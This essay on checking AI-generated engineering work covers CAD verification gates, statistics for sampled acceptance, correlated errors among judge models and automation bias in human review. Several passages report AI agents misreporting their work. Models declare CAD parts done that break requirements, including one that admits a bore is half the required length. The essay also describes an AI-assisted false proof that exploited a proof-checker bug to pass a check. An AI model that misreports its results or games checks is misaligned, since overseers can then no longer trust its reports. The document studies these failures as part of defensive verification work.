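Other floating wind concepts have earned this kind of approval. OE Digital's *Approval Granted for Floating Wind Platform That Includes Fish Farm* reports that the same society granted one for a design by China Longyuan. offshoreWIND.biz's *DNV and ABS Give Dual Nod to Wison's Floating Wind Foundation Designs* (2025) reports that DNV and the American Bureau of Shipping approved foundation technology from Wison New Energies that year. These reports show that an approval in principle is a normal early milestone for a floating platform, though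 they don't include the number of concepts that fail.

It is also unclear whose design the society approved. Yu and colleagues write that during the review "we responded with supplementary analyses and design revisions". This suggests that people at least directed the changes, though they may have either made them by hand or sent the questions back through the agent. A few clarified calculations would hardly matter, but if engineers resized the columns or rearranged the moorings, the approved platform was a joint product and the approval is weaker evidence for an autonomous design loop. It also matters whether the 255.5-tonne figure is from before or after the revisions.

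The agent's logs should be enough to settle this. The system stores a fingerprint of the files at every stage, and the team used these records to trace each of the society's questions to the calculation behind it. Comparing the files from before the first round and after the third would show what changed, and the tool call records should help show who changed it.

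## Checking AI output automatically before it is used

The wind-platform agent ranked its designs with a score, so cheap steel could make up for a short fatigue life. With a gate, an artefact has to meet every condition on a list, so doing well on one can't make up for failing another. A firm can therefore use a generator it doesn't trust, because if the check works, any bracket that passes has its bolt holes in the right places, whether a designer, a good model or a bad model drew it.

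### Why the agent should not decide when it has finished

Rodrigues, Rodrigues and Reddy G (2026), in *Done Is Not Correct*, measured how often an agent is wrong when it checks its own work and reports that a part is ready. They gave four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek-V3.2, 13 written tasks for simple parts such as a flange, a stepped shaft and an L-shaped bracket. Each model wrote CAD code for each task three times, and a program measured the resulting solids.

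Without feedback, the agents reported success on 153 of 156 attempts. In 22 attempts (14.1%), the agent reported success on a valid solid that broke at least one requirement. When an agent had to see measurements of its final geometry before its report counted, these silent failures fell to 5 (3.2%), and the share of reported successes that were correct rose from 64% to 96%. When agents received the same measurements but could still report success on code that the software had not yet measured, only 68% of their reports were correct.

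Under the stricter rule, the agent still decides when a part is done. In one of the five remaining failures, a DeepSeek agent made a bushing whose bore stopped 15 mm into a 30 mm part. The agent noted in its final message that the bore was half the required length, then declared the part done. A program that compared the bore's length with the required length would have rejected the part. Newer models may make this mistake less often, but a firm can rule it out with almost no effort by adding such a check.

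*CADSmith* (2026) uses a second AI model to make the decision from exact measurements and three views of the part. That model may detect a fault nobody thought to list, but it may also miss a wrong number. *CAD-from-Code* (2026) notes that such judgements vary and do not directly certify exact geometry. It also warns that a score for overall similarity to a reference shape can hide a wrong dimension or a faulty local feature.

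A gate is an ordinary program that decides whether AI output can be used. The verifier in *PhyCAD* (2026), which scores a model's output during training, first checks that the CAD program runs and produces a valid solid, then that the size and required features match the request, and finally that the part passes a finite element analysis. A part that fails one check doesn't reach the next, so the slow simulation runs only on parts with acceptable geometry.

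### How an admitted part can still be wrong

Let *R* be the requirement, *S* its formalisation and *V* the verifier that tests *S*. The generator takes an input *i*, such as the loads and the available space, and produces an artefact *o*. Tan's guarantee for an automatic gate is

*V* accepts (*i*, *o*) ⇒ *S*(*i*, *o*) is true,

for every valid input, provided that *V* is sound. The generator does not appear in this statement, which is why nobody has to trust it. But *R* does not appear either. An admitted artefact can therefore fail its requirement because the formalisation missed something (a failure of fidelity) or because the verifier misapplied the formalisation (a failure of soundness).

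The L-shaped bracket that Rodrigues and colleagues used illustrates the fidelity problem. Its specification gave a 60 × 40 mm base and an 8 mm wall. The checking program treated 40 mm as the overall depth. A mechanical engineer, who graded a sample of parts without seeing the program's verdicts, assumed that the wall stood outside the base, which makes the bracket 48 mm deep. The engineer and the program disagreed on 14 of 81 parts, ten of which were L-shaped brackets. The measurements were correct, but a gate that used one interpretation of the specification would reject every bracket made to the other.

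The study's first checking program did not measure how deep holes were, so it passed an 8 mm plate with holes only 5 mm deep. After a review to find such weaknesses, the researchers tightened the checks and regraded 519 stored attempts. Eighteen verdicts changed from pass to fail, and none changed from fail to pass.

The shallow holes were a failure of soundness if the written condition was "four through-holes", because the program misapplied it. The programmer then has to fix the code. If the condition was "four holes of this radius", the program worked properly and the failure was one of fidelity, so the engineer who approved the condition has to change it.

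A verifier is sound if it accepts only what meets its conditions, and a mathematical proof can show that it is. In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026), AI agents wrote such proofs for programs that check the answers of logic solvers, which determine whether a set of conditions can all hold at once. The project also found soundness defects in five solvers and three proof checkers, some of them widely used, so even tools with a long record of use need to be checked.

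A bug in proof-checking software can let a false proof pass. In July 2026, Lean (2026) fixed a bug in the core of its proof assistant that had allowed it to accept proofs of false statements. According to Tildes' *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Ramana Kumar had published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers, that relied on the bug. The developers pushed a fix an hour after someone reported the bug. A separate checker, nanoda, did not have this bug but had a different one, and Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both. A second checker therefore protects better against accidental errors than against an AI model that training has pushed to pass the check by any means.

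No proof can show that a set of conditions captures a requirement written in ordinary language, because both the conditions and the requirement would have to be in formal language. If a requirement is already formal, such as a data format that a standard defines as a schema, the team can use it directly as the formalisation.

For everything else, AI can at least help people find mistakes. In *claimcheck* (Amster and Baker, 2026), one model translates the formal conditions back into plain English without seeing the requirement, and a separate model compares the result with the requirement and names any difference. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) adds a step that turns the plain-English version into formal conditions again and uses a solver to test whether they are equivalent to the originals. These methods should be good at catching a mistyped limit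 or a lost "not". They can't catch something that the requirement itself leaves out, such as how the pump vibrates, because every translation will still agree with the requirement.

### Good work that a gate rejects

Soundness restricts only what a gate may admit. A gate that rejects everything is perfectly sound and completely useless.

Real verifiers also reject some good work. *Model-Based Testing of an Intermediate Verifier Using Executable Operational Semantics* (2025) describes tests of Boogie, a tool that tries to prove programs correct, on randomly generated programs. The tests found no incorrect program that Boogie passed, but it rejected about 20% of the correct ones. Some of these rejections are unavoidable because no tool can determine whether every program is correct. CAD gates have a milder version of the problem. If a gate requires a beam to have exactly six flat faces, it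 will reject a model with one face split in two, even though the shape is the same. Such rejections delay the work but don't make it less safe, as long as the fallback does the job properly.

An automatic check before use is worth having when the output is hard to produce but easy to check. For example, the solvers in Philipp's project may have to search for a long time to establish that a set of conditions has no solution. They can then record each step of the proof and the earlier steps it depends on, so the checker only has to follow them. Likewise, a designer may need hours to model a bracket, but software can measure its holes in seconds.

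An AI tool adds nothing if checking its output means repeating the work. For example, a program verifies that a stress is below its limit by comparing the two numbers, which is the whole task. At the other extreme, a model can easily list the loads a bracket will carry in service, but no program can verify that the list is complete.

A check doesn't have to be much faster than the original work if a wrong answer would do enough harm. In Philipp's project, checking 3,726 solver answers took about 22 minutes, and the verification run that produced them took 23. The extra time wouldn't be worthwhile for a rough cost estimate, but it probably would be for software that protects a bank's encryption keys.

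### One gate among 17 work units

The fullest example of a gate in mechanical engineering is Tan's October 2026 study of a wing spar, the main beam inside a wing. It analysed a 2.4-metre aluminium segment, clamped at one end and loaded in either direction at the other. A web with four round holes joins two flanges, and three stiffeners brace the web. Only one of the 17 work units, writing the CAD program, had an automatic gate. Before the program was written, Tan fixed the requirements, criteria, tools and acceptance rules, and recorded digital fingerprints of 61 items so that any later change would show.

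Claude Opus 5.5 received the instructions in a fresh session. It could not see the verifier, any later results or the existing CAD program that Tan used as a reference for the same spar. It wrote its own program in about 40 seconds. The gate then ran the program, which had 120 seconds to produce exactly one STEP file in metres. The gate loaded this file in a separate process and made 23 checks, so that it did not rely on anything the program reported about itself.

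| What the gate examined | Number of checks |
|---|---|
| Units, a file that isn't empty, and valid surfaces | 3 |
| Six flat faces of the right kinds, with four holes in the web and none elsewhere | 3 |
| Positions and outlines of the flanges and web | 4 |
| Centres, radii and directions of the holes | 3 |
| Positions and outlines of the stiffeners | 4 |
| Surface areas | 4 |
| Overall size and span | 2 |

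Positions and radii had to be right to within a thousandth of a millimetre. Claude's first program passed all 23 checks. If the gate had rejected it, Claude would have received a list of the failed conditions and could have tried twice more. After a third rejection, an engineer would have written the program, which would have had to pass the same gate.

Tan tested the gate on 32 cases before the study. Of these, 25 had an expected decision, and the gate matched it every time. It admitted four good programs, including one that built the spar by a different method, reported three failed runs and rejected 18 bad programs. Three of the 18 tried to use the network, write files where they shouldn't or start another program. The other 15 were copies of the reference program, each with a deliberate geometric fault. Six of those show which faults each check catches.

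| Planted fault | Conditions that caught it |
|---|---|
| One hole moved by 1 mm | Holes |
| Hole radius of 59 mm instead of 60 mm | Holes, areas |
| Stiffener on the wrong side of the web | Stiffeners |
| Flange edge kinked between correct end points | Flange outline, areas |
| Geometry in metres exported as millimetres | Units, areas, overall size, all positions |
| Program prints the correct overall size but moves a hole | Holes |

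The number of checks is a poor measure of a gate's quality. Without the three hole checks, a part with a moved hole would have passed the other 20, because moving a hole changes neither the areas nor the overall size. The smallest planted faults were 1 mm, a thousand times the gate's tolerance, so these cases don't show that the gate would reject a hole 0.01 mm out of place. Tan also ran 19 separate tests of the gate's logic, which may have covered this.

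A complete set of conditions may matter more than tight tolerances. When Rodrigues and colleagues halved every tolerance in their checks, no verdict changed, because the faulty parts had gross errors such as a missing recess or a hole on the wrong circle.

The gate checked only the listed geometry, so Tan separately judged whether the model suited the analysis. During this review, Tan found some unnecessary code in the program but left it in, because the rules allowed changes only through the gate's repair loop, and a manual edit would have produced a program that the gate had never checked.

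### Why a stress at half the limit did not pass

An established solver calculated the stresses, with no AI involved. The flange stress that counted towards the criterion was 246.5 megapascals (MPa), well below the allowable 469 MPa, but the criterion also required the result to have converged.

A finite element result depends partly on the size of the elements. Once the mesh is fine enough, making it finer barely changes the answer, and analysts call the result converged. The study used meshes of 3,218, 12,152 and 47,046 elements and compared the two finer ones:

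change = |fine − medium| / |fine|.

Before the run, Tan had set limits of 1% for deflection and buckling and 5% for stress. The results at the highest load were as follows.

| Quantity | Medium mesh | Fine mesh | Change | Converged? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tip deflection | 31.351 mm | 31.354 mm | 0.01% | Yes |
| Web stress | 177.5 MPa | 183.9 MPa | 3.5% | Yes |
| Stiffener stress | 98.4 MPa | 117.8 MPa | 16.4% | No |
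| Flange stress | 182.6 MPa | 246.5 MPa | 25.9% | No |

The flange stress would still have to nearly double to reach the allowable of 469, but an engineer can learn very little from that margin if the stress was calculated at a sharp corner or a rigid support. At those points, the stress in an idealised model can keep growing as the analyst refines the mesh, so its value depends more on the mesh than on the metal. EASA's *Modelling & Simulation* (2020), a non-binding proposal from the European aviation regulator, lists both mesh convergence and such unbounded stresses among the things to check in a strength analysis.

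The evaluation program therefore returned "not converged" for all four stress criteria (two load levels in each direction), and these were referred to a person for judgement. Tan recorded the unresolved stresses as a limitation of the study and did not claim that the spar was strong enough.

The buckling criteria passed under the same kind of rule. Linear theory predicts that the spar would buckle at 4.835 times the load in the worse loading direction, and the criterion required a factor of at least 1.5. The factor changed by only 0.1% between the two finer meshes. The calculation assumes a perfectly shaped spar with no sideways support.

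Another comparison went to human judgement even though the nonlinear analysis agreed with the linear one to within the 5% limit. Tan had declared in advance that the model's method of applying the load at the tip might not be valid once the tip rotated. The nonlinear run did show a moment imbalance of about 0.02%, almost exactly what that weakness would produce.

### The corner that the rule did not cover

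Tan had expected the stress to keep rising at the clamped end, so the approved rule excluded the first 0.20 m of the flange from the criterion and required the peak there to be reported separately. That peak reached 340.2 MPa on the finest mesh. The highest stress in the rest of the flange was at the opposite end, at a corner the rule did not exclude, where the load entered the spar through a rigid connection.

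This was a failure of fidelity. The evaluation program applied the rule correctly, but the person who wrote and approved it had considered only one of the two ends.

After recording the verdicts, Tan looked at the flange with 0.20 m left out at both ends. The stress there changed by 0.2%, from 179.4 to 179.7 MPa. Adopting this exclusion as the criterion would have given the flange a pass, but the study left any new rule to a later version and a new run. That is the right policy, because anyone allowed to choose exclusion zones after seeing the results can remove any peak, real or not. The stress criteria as a whole would still have failed under the new rule, because the stiffener stress changed by 13% even with the elements nearest the flanges left out.

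If the peak at the tip comes only from the modelling, the flaw in the rule only wasted an engineer's time. The opposite mistake, an exclusion zone that is too large, is more dangerous because it can hide a real peak, and the criterion then passes without any sign that something is missing.

### What one run can support

The study is good evidence that an engineer can build a gate like this and stick to its rules when the results are awkward. It provides almost no evidence of how often a model passes the gate, since even a generator that passes only one attempt in 20 could pass on its first try.

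AI also contributed to the specification, supplying the starting values for the spar's geometry and helping to draft the acceptance criteria. Tan, who led the study, approved both, and the criteria had no independent review. If one of the dimensions had been wrong, the model would have built the wrong spar and the gate would have accepted it.

The gate supports a claim about one CAD model. Tan does not claim that the spar is safe or that the workflow as a whole is dependable. The later controls carry the claim about the model forward only in a limited sense. The meshing program accepts only the admitted geometry, and the solver starts only after another program has checked all 21 of its input files. As in the bracket redesign, a wrong load could still pass every check.

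### Building and testing a gate

A team that wants a gate for its brackets could work through these steps:

1. Put each condition next to the sentence of the requirement it comes from. A sentence without a condition needs a person to check it. Then ask someone who hasn't seen the requirement to describe the part from the conditions alone. This would probably have exposed the bracket that was either 40 or 48 mm deep.

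2. Measure the artefact itself, in a separate process, and ignore whatever the generator reports about it.

3. Feed the gate parts that are known to be good, including one built in an unusual way. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) applies the same idea to software, where a faithful specification should pass a correct program. If the gate rejects a good part, the conditions may be too narrow.

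4. Feed it parts with one deliberate fault each. Every condition needs at least one fault that no other condition would catch, and some faults should lie close to the limit. For a position tolerance of 0.2 mm, that means one hole with an error of 0.19 mm and another with 0.21 mm. Faulty parts also reveal a check that isn't running at all. In Philipp's project, one comparison compared no files because the file names were wrong.

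5. Damage the verifier on purpose, for example by deleting a check or changing "greater than" to "greater than or equal to", and run the tests again. If they still pass, they are too weak. Philipp's agents had written tests for a program that reads solver input, and 15 of 18 such changes got past them. It took 101 more tests to catch all 18. The code that reports the verdict needs the same treatment. One altered checker printed "verified" every time it rejected something, and it still passed formal verification, because at that stage the proof did not cover the printing.

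6. Give the gate to someone who did not build it and ask them to get a bad part through. One of the specifications in Philipp's project went through six independent reviews, and four of them found flaws, although the project's own validation tool had reported full success each time.

7. Freeze the conditions, tolerances and software versions before anyone sees a result, and make sure the agent can't edit them. Freezing protects a wrong condition as well as a right one, so the team also needs a way to change them. Each change should create a new version, and the team should then recheck every part that depends on it.

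8. Limit the number of attempts and declare the fallback. Each retry gives the generator another chance to produce a part whose fault no condition covers.

9. Record every decision, and from time to time have an engineer grade a sample of admitted and rejected parts without seeing the verdicts. When Rodrigues and colleagues did this, the engineer overturned 4 of 62 verdicts on parts other than the ambiguous bracket. All four were parts that the program had failed and the engineer would have passed.

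## Accepting work that a program cannot fully check

A machine shop that makes aircraft brackets may write thousands of inspection summaries a year. If an AI model drafts them, a program can confirm that every mandatory field is filled and every value is within its permitted range, but only an engineer can confirm that a draft gives the right reason for rejecting a hole. Because the shop writes so many summaries, it can measure how often the drafts are wrong and then accept some drafts unread. Tan suggests sampled acceptance for this kind of recurring work.

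### Measuring the errors that get through

The shop scores each draft, accepts those above a threshold and sends the rest to an engineer. Coverage is the share of all drafts that the shop accepts. The error rate is the share of accepted drafts that violate the formalisation. If the shop accepts 800 of 1,000 drafts and 8 of those 800 violate the formalisation, coverage is 80% and the error rate is 1%.

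The 8 errors should be divided by the number of accepted drafts, not by all 1,000, because otherwise a rule that accepted nothing would have a perfect record. Tan therefore sets both a maximum error rate among accepted items and a minimum coverage, and the firm must show, with stated confidence, that its rule meets both at once.

To calibrate the rule, the shop draws a random sample of drafts from one fixed version of the model, and engineers label each draft right or wrong. The shop compares the labels with the scores to choose a threshold, then should test that threshold on a fresh sample. If it tries 20 thresholds on one sample and keeps the one with the fewest errors, part of that threshold's apparent accuracy will be luck.

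A model's stated confidence means little as part of the score until it is calibrated. When Rodrigues and colleagues had models write CAD parts without feedback, DeepSeek-V3.2 reported an average confidence of 0.99 and got 36% of its parts right, while Qwen3.7-Max reported 1.00 and got 85% right. Once the models had to look at measurements of their parts, stated confidence helped separate good parts from bad for three of the four models.

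The engineers' labels can be wrong too. *Large Language Models and their Awareness of Mechanics and Spatial Geometry* (2026) describes a benchmark of simulation models for mechanical systems. The best proprietary AI model found about as many human errors in the benchmark's task definitions and reference solutions as it made on two levels of the test. If the shop's engineers notice only 80% of the wrong summaries, a measured error rate of 1% means a true rate of 1.25%. Two engineers can label part of the sample separately to see how often they differ. Their differences may also reveal an ambiguous specification like the one for the L-shaped bracket.

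### Why the sample has to be so large

The 299 error-free outputs needed for a 1% limit are one case of a general rule. If the drafts are independent of one another, a run of *k* accepted drafts has to be so long that, with a true error rate at the limit *α*, it would be free of errors at most 5% of the time:

(1 − *α*)^*k* ≤ 0.05, so *k* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *α*).

For small limits the answer is close to 3/*α*, which means that a limit ten times stricter takes about ten times as many labels.

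| Limit on the error rate | Accepted items needed, with no errors | Items to label if the rule accepts 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | about 74 |
| 1% | 299 | about 374 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 3,744 |

If an engineer needs ten minutes to label a summary, labeling enough of them takes about 62 hours for the 1% limit and about 624 hours for the 0.1% limit. The shop could label only the accepted drafts, but then it would learn nothing about the good work its rule rejects.

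A test that allows no errors also fails many good rules. If the true error rate is 0.5%, half the limit, the chance of 299 correct drafts in a row is only about 22%. At 0.1%, it is still only 74%. The shop can plan to allow one error instead, but it then needs 473 accepted drafts to support the same 1% limit. In practice, either the true error rate has to be well below 1% or the shop has to check many more than 299 drafts.

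The result also depends on later drafts resembling the sample. A new measuring machine or a customer with unfamiliar forms can change the error rate even if the AI model stays the same. The shop therefore has to keep checking a few accepted drafts after calibration, and recalibrate if the work has changed.

None of this can cover a one-off design, because the probability in the calculation is a frequency over many similar cases, and a floating wind platform has few. Even if the platform agent's internal reviewer had judged all 11 of its reference projects correctly, an error rate as high as 24% would be compatible with that record. A firm could enlarge the sample by counting every steel structure it has ever designed, but the error rate across brackets, towers and hulls would be a poor guide to the error rate for this hull. Tan also does not let a firm fill the gap with a subjective probability.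 An expert may reasonably feel 95% sure of a design, but the firm should record that as a judgement for which someone is accountable.

### When several models agree

Labels are expensive, but accepting whatever several models agree on instead is risky because their errors aren't independent. If they were, three models that were each wrong 10% of the time would all be wrong together in only 1 in 1,000 cases.

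*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one leaderboard of multiple-choice questions, two models that both got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, where random guessing would give 33%. Models from the same company agreed on more of their errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. This makes cross-checking one leading model with another less reliable.

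A panel of models can therefore be worth far fewer votes than it has members. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. The effective number of independent votes is

*n* = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*),

where *k* is the number of models and *φ* is the average correlation between two models' errors. With nine models and a correlation of 0.391, *n* is 2.18. Adding more models of the same kind could never raise it above about 2.6. The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of the questions, while its best member alone scored 71.8%. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, although independent models of that accuracy would have been right almost always.

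In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%.

These questions all had a few fixed answers, so two models could easily choose the same wrong one. A stress can take many values, so if two models independently calculate 183.9 MPa, they probably haven't both slipped in the arithmetic. But they may both have treated a free edge as clamped, which would give them the same wrong stress. A hand calculation or a physical test that doesn't share the assumption is a better cross-check than a third model.

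Asking one model the same question repeatedly can reveal how much its answers vary, but not an error it makes every time. *Two Truths and A Lie?* (2026) tested how well off-the-shelf models judge the quality of engineering requirements, and found that their verdicts varied so much from run to run that a single run was statistically unreliable.

Agreement can still be part of the score in sampled acceptance. Correlated errors don't invalidate a properly calibrated rule, because its error rate comes from the engineers' labels, not from the vote. But they make agreement less informative, so the shop may have to set a higher threshold and accept fewer drafts.

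### Does the rule beat the people who do the work now?

An error rate of 1% is an improvement only if the existing process does worse on the same items. Tan's comparison, which the bracket example used for a sound gate, also covers sampled acceptance. The share of correct outputs rises by at least

*P*(*E*) × (*q* − *η* − *γ*).

Here *P*(*E*) is the coverage, *q* is the existing process's error rate on the accepted items, and *η* is the rule's error rate on the same items. The fidelity error, *γ*, is the share of accepted items whose only fault is one the formalisation leaves out.

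Rejected items make no difference, because the formula assumes that the fallback matches the existing process. On accepted items, the existing process is right with probability 1 − *q*, and the AI output is right with probability at least 1 − *η* − *γ*. The difference is at least *q* − *η* − *γ*, and it applies only to the accepted share of the work, *P*(*E*).

"At least" is there because an output can break the formalisation and still do its job. Suppose the formalisation demands the room temperature on every summary, but one customer has no use for it. A summary for that customer without the temperature counts as an error in *η*, although nothing is really wrong with it. If *ω* is the share of accepted items like this, the exact gain is

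*P*(*E*) × (*q* − *η* − *γ* + *ω*).

*ω* can't be negative, and it can't exceed *η*, because every such item is already part of *η*. This gives a range for the gain. With 80% of items accepted, a gate error of 1% and a fidelity error of 0.5%, the results are:

| Existing error rate on the accepted items | Lowest possible change in correct outputs | Highest possible change |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.8 × (0.03 − 0.01 − 0.005) = +1.2 points | +2.0 points |
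| 1% | 0.8 × (0.01 − 0.01 − 0.005) = −0.4 points | +0.4 points |

In the 3% case, the AI process is better whatever *ω* is. In the 1% case, the lower bound is negative, but the AI process is still better if more than half of the supposed gate errors are harmless. It is worse if fewer than half are, and the shop would have to look at the individual errors to find out.

During calibration, the shop can have the engineers answer two questions about each draft: does it meet the written conditions, and would it serve its purpose? The answers to the second question give the real error rate on accepted items, which equals *η* + *γ* − *ω*. The shop also has to audit its own people's summaries in the same way to measure *q*. Without *q*, it cannot make the comparison, and a team that has never measured its own error rate may well guess too low.

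Tan suggests withholding the draft from an engineer who takes over a rejected case, or having the engineer form a view before seeing it, so that a bad draft doesn't mislead them. These precautions support the assumption about the fallback but can't prove it.

### What happens when people judge AI output

When no verifier covers a one-off design, the only remaining check is human approval, and the errors that matter are hard to notice. On 9.9% of tasks in *Large Language Models and their Awareness of Mechanics and Spatial Geometry*, the eight best open-weight LLMs produced simulation models that failed to run. On another 17.1%, the simulation ran but contained a physical or kinematic error that was hard to detect.

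*Trust at Your Own Peril* (2025) compared systems-engineering documents written by language models with those written by human experts. The two sets scored as similar on a text-similarity measure, but a manual comparison showed that the models set requirements too early, gave unsupported estimates and specified too much. A reviewer who judges a document partly by whether it reads like an expert's work will get little warning of these flaws.

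Research on automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output, long predates language models. It distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they miss a problem because the system did not flag it. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) recounts that Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley described both over-reliance and its opposite, under-reliance, in 1997, and that good reliance means trusting a system about as much as it deserves in the situation.

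The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggestions labelled as coming from AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra work, or when they viewed AI more favourably. An approval screen with one button for "accept" and a long form for "reject" could similarly discourage engineers from rejecting faulty work.

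It is unclear how far these results apply to engineers. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) reviewed 22 studies of reliance on AI, and 20 of them used lay people or crowd workers. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found much weaker or no evidence of automation bias when specialists did tasks from their own work. Crowd workers often have little reason to check carefully, so the older experiments may exaggerate the problem.

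Expertise doesn't fully protect people from being misled by AI. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors and lay participants judged tutoring decisions using AI labels, some of which were wrong. When the AI label was wrong, tutors were also wrong 66% of the time, compared with 75.5% for lay participants. People who saw no AI suggestions did better on those questions.

### Choosing drones from numbers and pictures

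Xu, Martelaro and McComb (2025), in *Ceci N'est Pas un Drone*, ran an experiment closer to engineering. The participants were 29 drone hobbyists and 127 students from a second-year engineering design course, all at one US university. They chose the best AI-generated drone for each of three jobs, such as monitoring wildfires, from sets of 2, 8 and 16 designs. Each participant judged every set from interactive 3D renderings, from tables and charts of simulated performance, and from both together. The right answer was the design ranked highest by a standard method that weighted hover time, maximum lift, carrying capacity and cost equally.

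People chose most accurately when they saw only the numbers, less accurately when they also saw the rendering, and much less accurately when they saw only the rendering. The paper's figures for the spread of the students' choices imply that, in the two-drone problem, about 98% picked the better drone from the numbers, 66% from the numbers plus the rendering, and 10% from the rendering alone. Adding the rendering to the numbers lowered the students' accuracy by 0.63 standard deviations with two options and by 0.30 with 8 or 16. The hobbyists showed the same pattern, but their drop with 16 options was too small to be statistically significant.

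The better drone in the two-drone problem looked odd. Of the 155 participants who had chosen it from the numbers, 55 switched to the conventional one when they saw the numbers and the rendering together. One student wrote of another unusual design with the best statistics, "I don't think it would actually work in real life."

The drone's looks may have biased that student, or the student may have noticed a real problem. A rendering can show things the simulator leaves out, such as a motor that would be hard to replace or a frame that might shake in a crosswind. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the two explanations. "Accuracy" in this experiment means agreement with the simulator, so someone who correctly spotted a fault outside the simulation would have counted as wrong.

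Reviewers of high-consequence work should still see the shape at some point, because a rendering can reveal faults that no listed requirement covers, such as the gaps that GPT-6 Astra left in its designs. Xu and colleagues recommend showing the numbers first and the rendering afterwards. A reviewer who has already ranked the designs on performance then has to give a reason for overturning the ranking, and a specific fault, such as a propeller blocking the battery door, is a better reason than a sense that the design looks wrong.

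The participants were also less accurate with 8 or 16 designs than with two, though each set was for a different job, which may explain part of the difference. They were all students, most finished within 40 minutes, and they were choosing the best design rather than looking for faults. A practising engineer with a week and a stress report might behave differently. The blind grading in the study by Rodrigues and colleagues used only one practising engineer, who was also a co-author.

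### Are the existing design reviews enough?

Some of the people Edwards and colleagues interviewed at large aerospace organisations such as NASA thought that existing reviews would suit AI output well. Subsystem teams already examine one another's work at the requirements, design and test readiness reviews. The interviewees reasoned that people make mistakes just as AI does, so the checks that catch human mistakes should also catch the AI's. An engineering manager at a major defence contractor described the same policy: "If it passes the logic reviews, it gets approved."

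A NASA engineer, however, saw no reason to abandon the established reviews but thought they might need to be supplemented with automated AI review and more frequent human review as agents speed up the development of complex systems. Edwards and colleagues agree that firms may need separate checkpoints for AI-generated work as the number of design iterations grows. Several interviewees also wanted AI tools to show exactly what they had changed, not just the finished result.

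The case for relying on existing reviews is strongest when a fault looks the same whoever made it. An inspector can measure a misplaced hole without knowing whether a designer or a model put it there. Software also offers some encouraging evidence. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) followed a company that had told its developers to double their output. Developers were busier after merging code changes labelled as AI-written, but they opened no more bug fixes than the overall rise in activity would explain. The researchers call this result suggestive because their data could not link a fix to the change that made it necessary. A software team can also repair a released fault far more cheaply than a bracket maker can.

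But a review that works for human designs may depend on things that AI changes, such as the volume of designs. Suppose one in 20 designs arriving for review is faulty, and the review catches 90% of those. A team that releases 10 designs a month lets a fault through about every 20 months. If AI helps the team release 100 a month, a fault gets through about every two months, even if the drafts are no worse and the reviewers no more tired. The rate doesn't rise this way if the firm uses the extra speed to try more ideas and still releases 10 a month.

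Reviewers also rely on being able to ask the designer why. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 software practitioners from 31 countries about code changes written by AI. The burden came from changes that arrived without a rationale, evidence of testing or a person who took ownership, because reviewers then had to supply what was missing. Respondents did not reject changes just because AI had written them. A design review would face the same burden if nobody could explain why the flange is 6 mm thick.

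The extra checks therefore seem worth having, but the interviews can't show how many a firm needs. Nobody in the study compared the faults that reviews caught in AI designs with those caught in human ones. A firm could collect this data itself by recording, for each fault found at a review, whether AI drafted the work and which earlier check should have caught it.

### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

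The review practice with the most evidence is to have people form their own judgement before they see the AI's recommendation. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which this reduced over-reliance. Explanations from the AI are less dependable. They can make people more likely to accept wrong advice, and they seem to help mainly when checking an answer is much easier than working it out.

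*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) studied a stricter version, in which a person and an AI system judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer stands; otherwise, a second person who hasn't seen the AI's answer decides. The study calculated how this method would have performed by recombining more than 41,000 recorded human decisions from 10 datasets, including skin cancer diagnosis, deepfake detection and predictions of rearrest. None came from engineering. The method was more accurate in all 10 datasets than giving people the AI's advice and letting them decide, by an average of 4.45 percentage points. It needed the second person in 22% to 49% of cases.

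This average is impressive, but the breakdown matters more for high-consequence work. Separate judgement was 10.4 points more accurate than advice when the AI was right and 11.9 points less accurate when the AI was wrong. Separate judgement was more accurate overall because the AI was right 77% of the time.

The difference comes from how people handled disagreement. People whose answer was contradicted by the advice mostly kept it, so they rejected 80% of the wrong advice but adopted only 34% of the correct advice. The second person, who had no answer to defend, sided with the AI in 71% of the disagreements where the AI was right but rejected its answer in only 47% of those where it was wrong.

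A firm that fears a missed fault more than a delay should keep the engineer's and the AI's judgements separate and investigate when they differ. If an engineer thinks a bracket will crack and the AI's analysis predicts that it won't, someone should find out why before anyone releases the part, with a calculation or a test if necessary, rather than getting a second opinion and going with the majority.

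Most engineering artefacts can't be judged with a yes or no, so a reviewer needs another way to form an independent judgement. Before opening an AI-drafted stress report, an analyst could write down the loads, the supports and a rough hand estimate of the highest stress. If the estimate is 120 MPa and the report gives 35 MPa, one of them is wrong. This takes perhaps an hour. It also helps the analyst notice missing loads, because they make their own list before seeing the AI's, which might look complete.

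### Seeded errors and recorded reasons

A firm can test its reviewers much as it tests a gate, by planting faults in some drafts and counting how many the reviewers find. The planted faults should resemble those that AI tools produce, such as a simulation that runs with the wrong support or an estimate with no source.

A test that uses planted faults to measure reviewers also has to count the good drafts they wrongly reject, because someone who rejected every draft would find every fault. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* draws this lesson from the research on reliance, where catching errors means little unless the person also leaves correct work alone.

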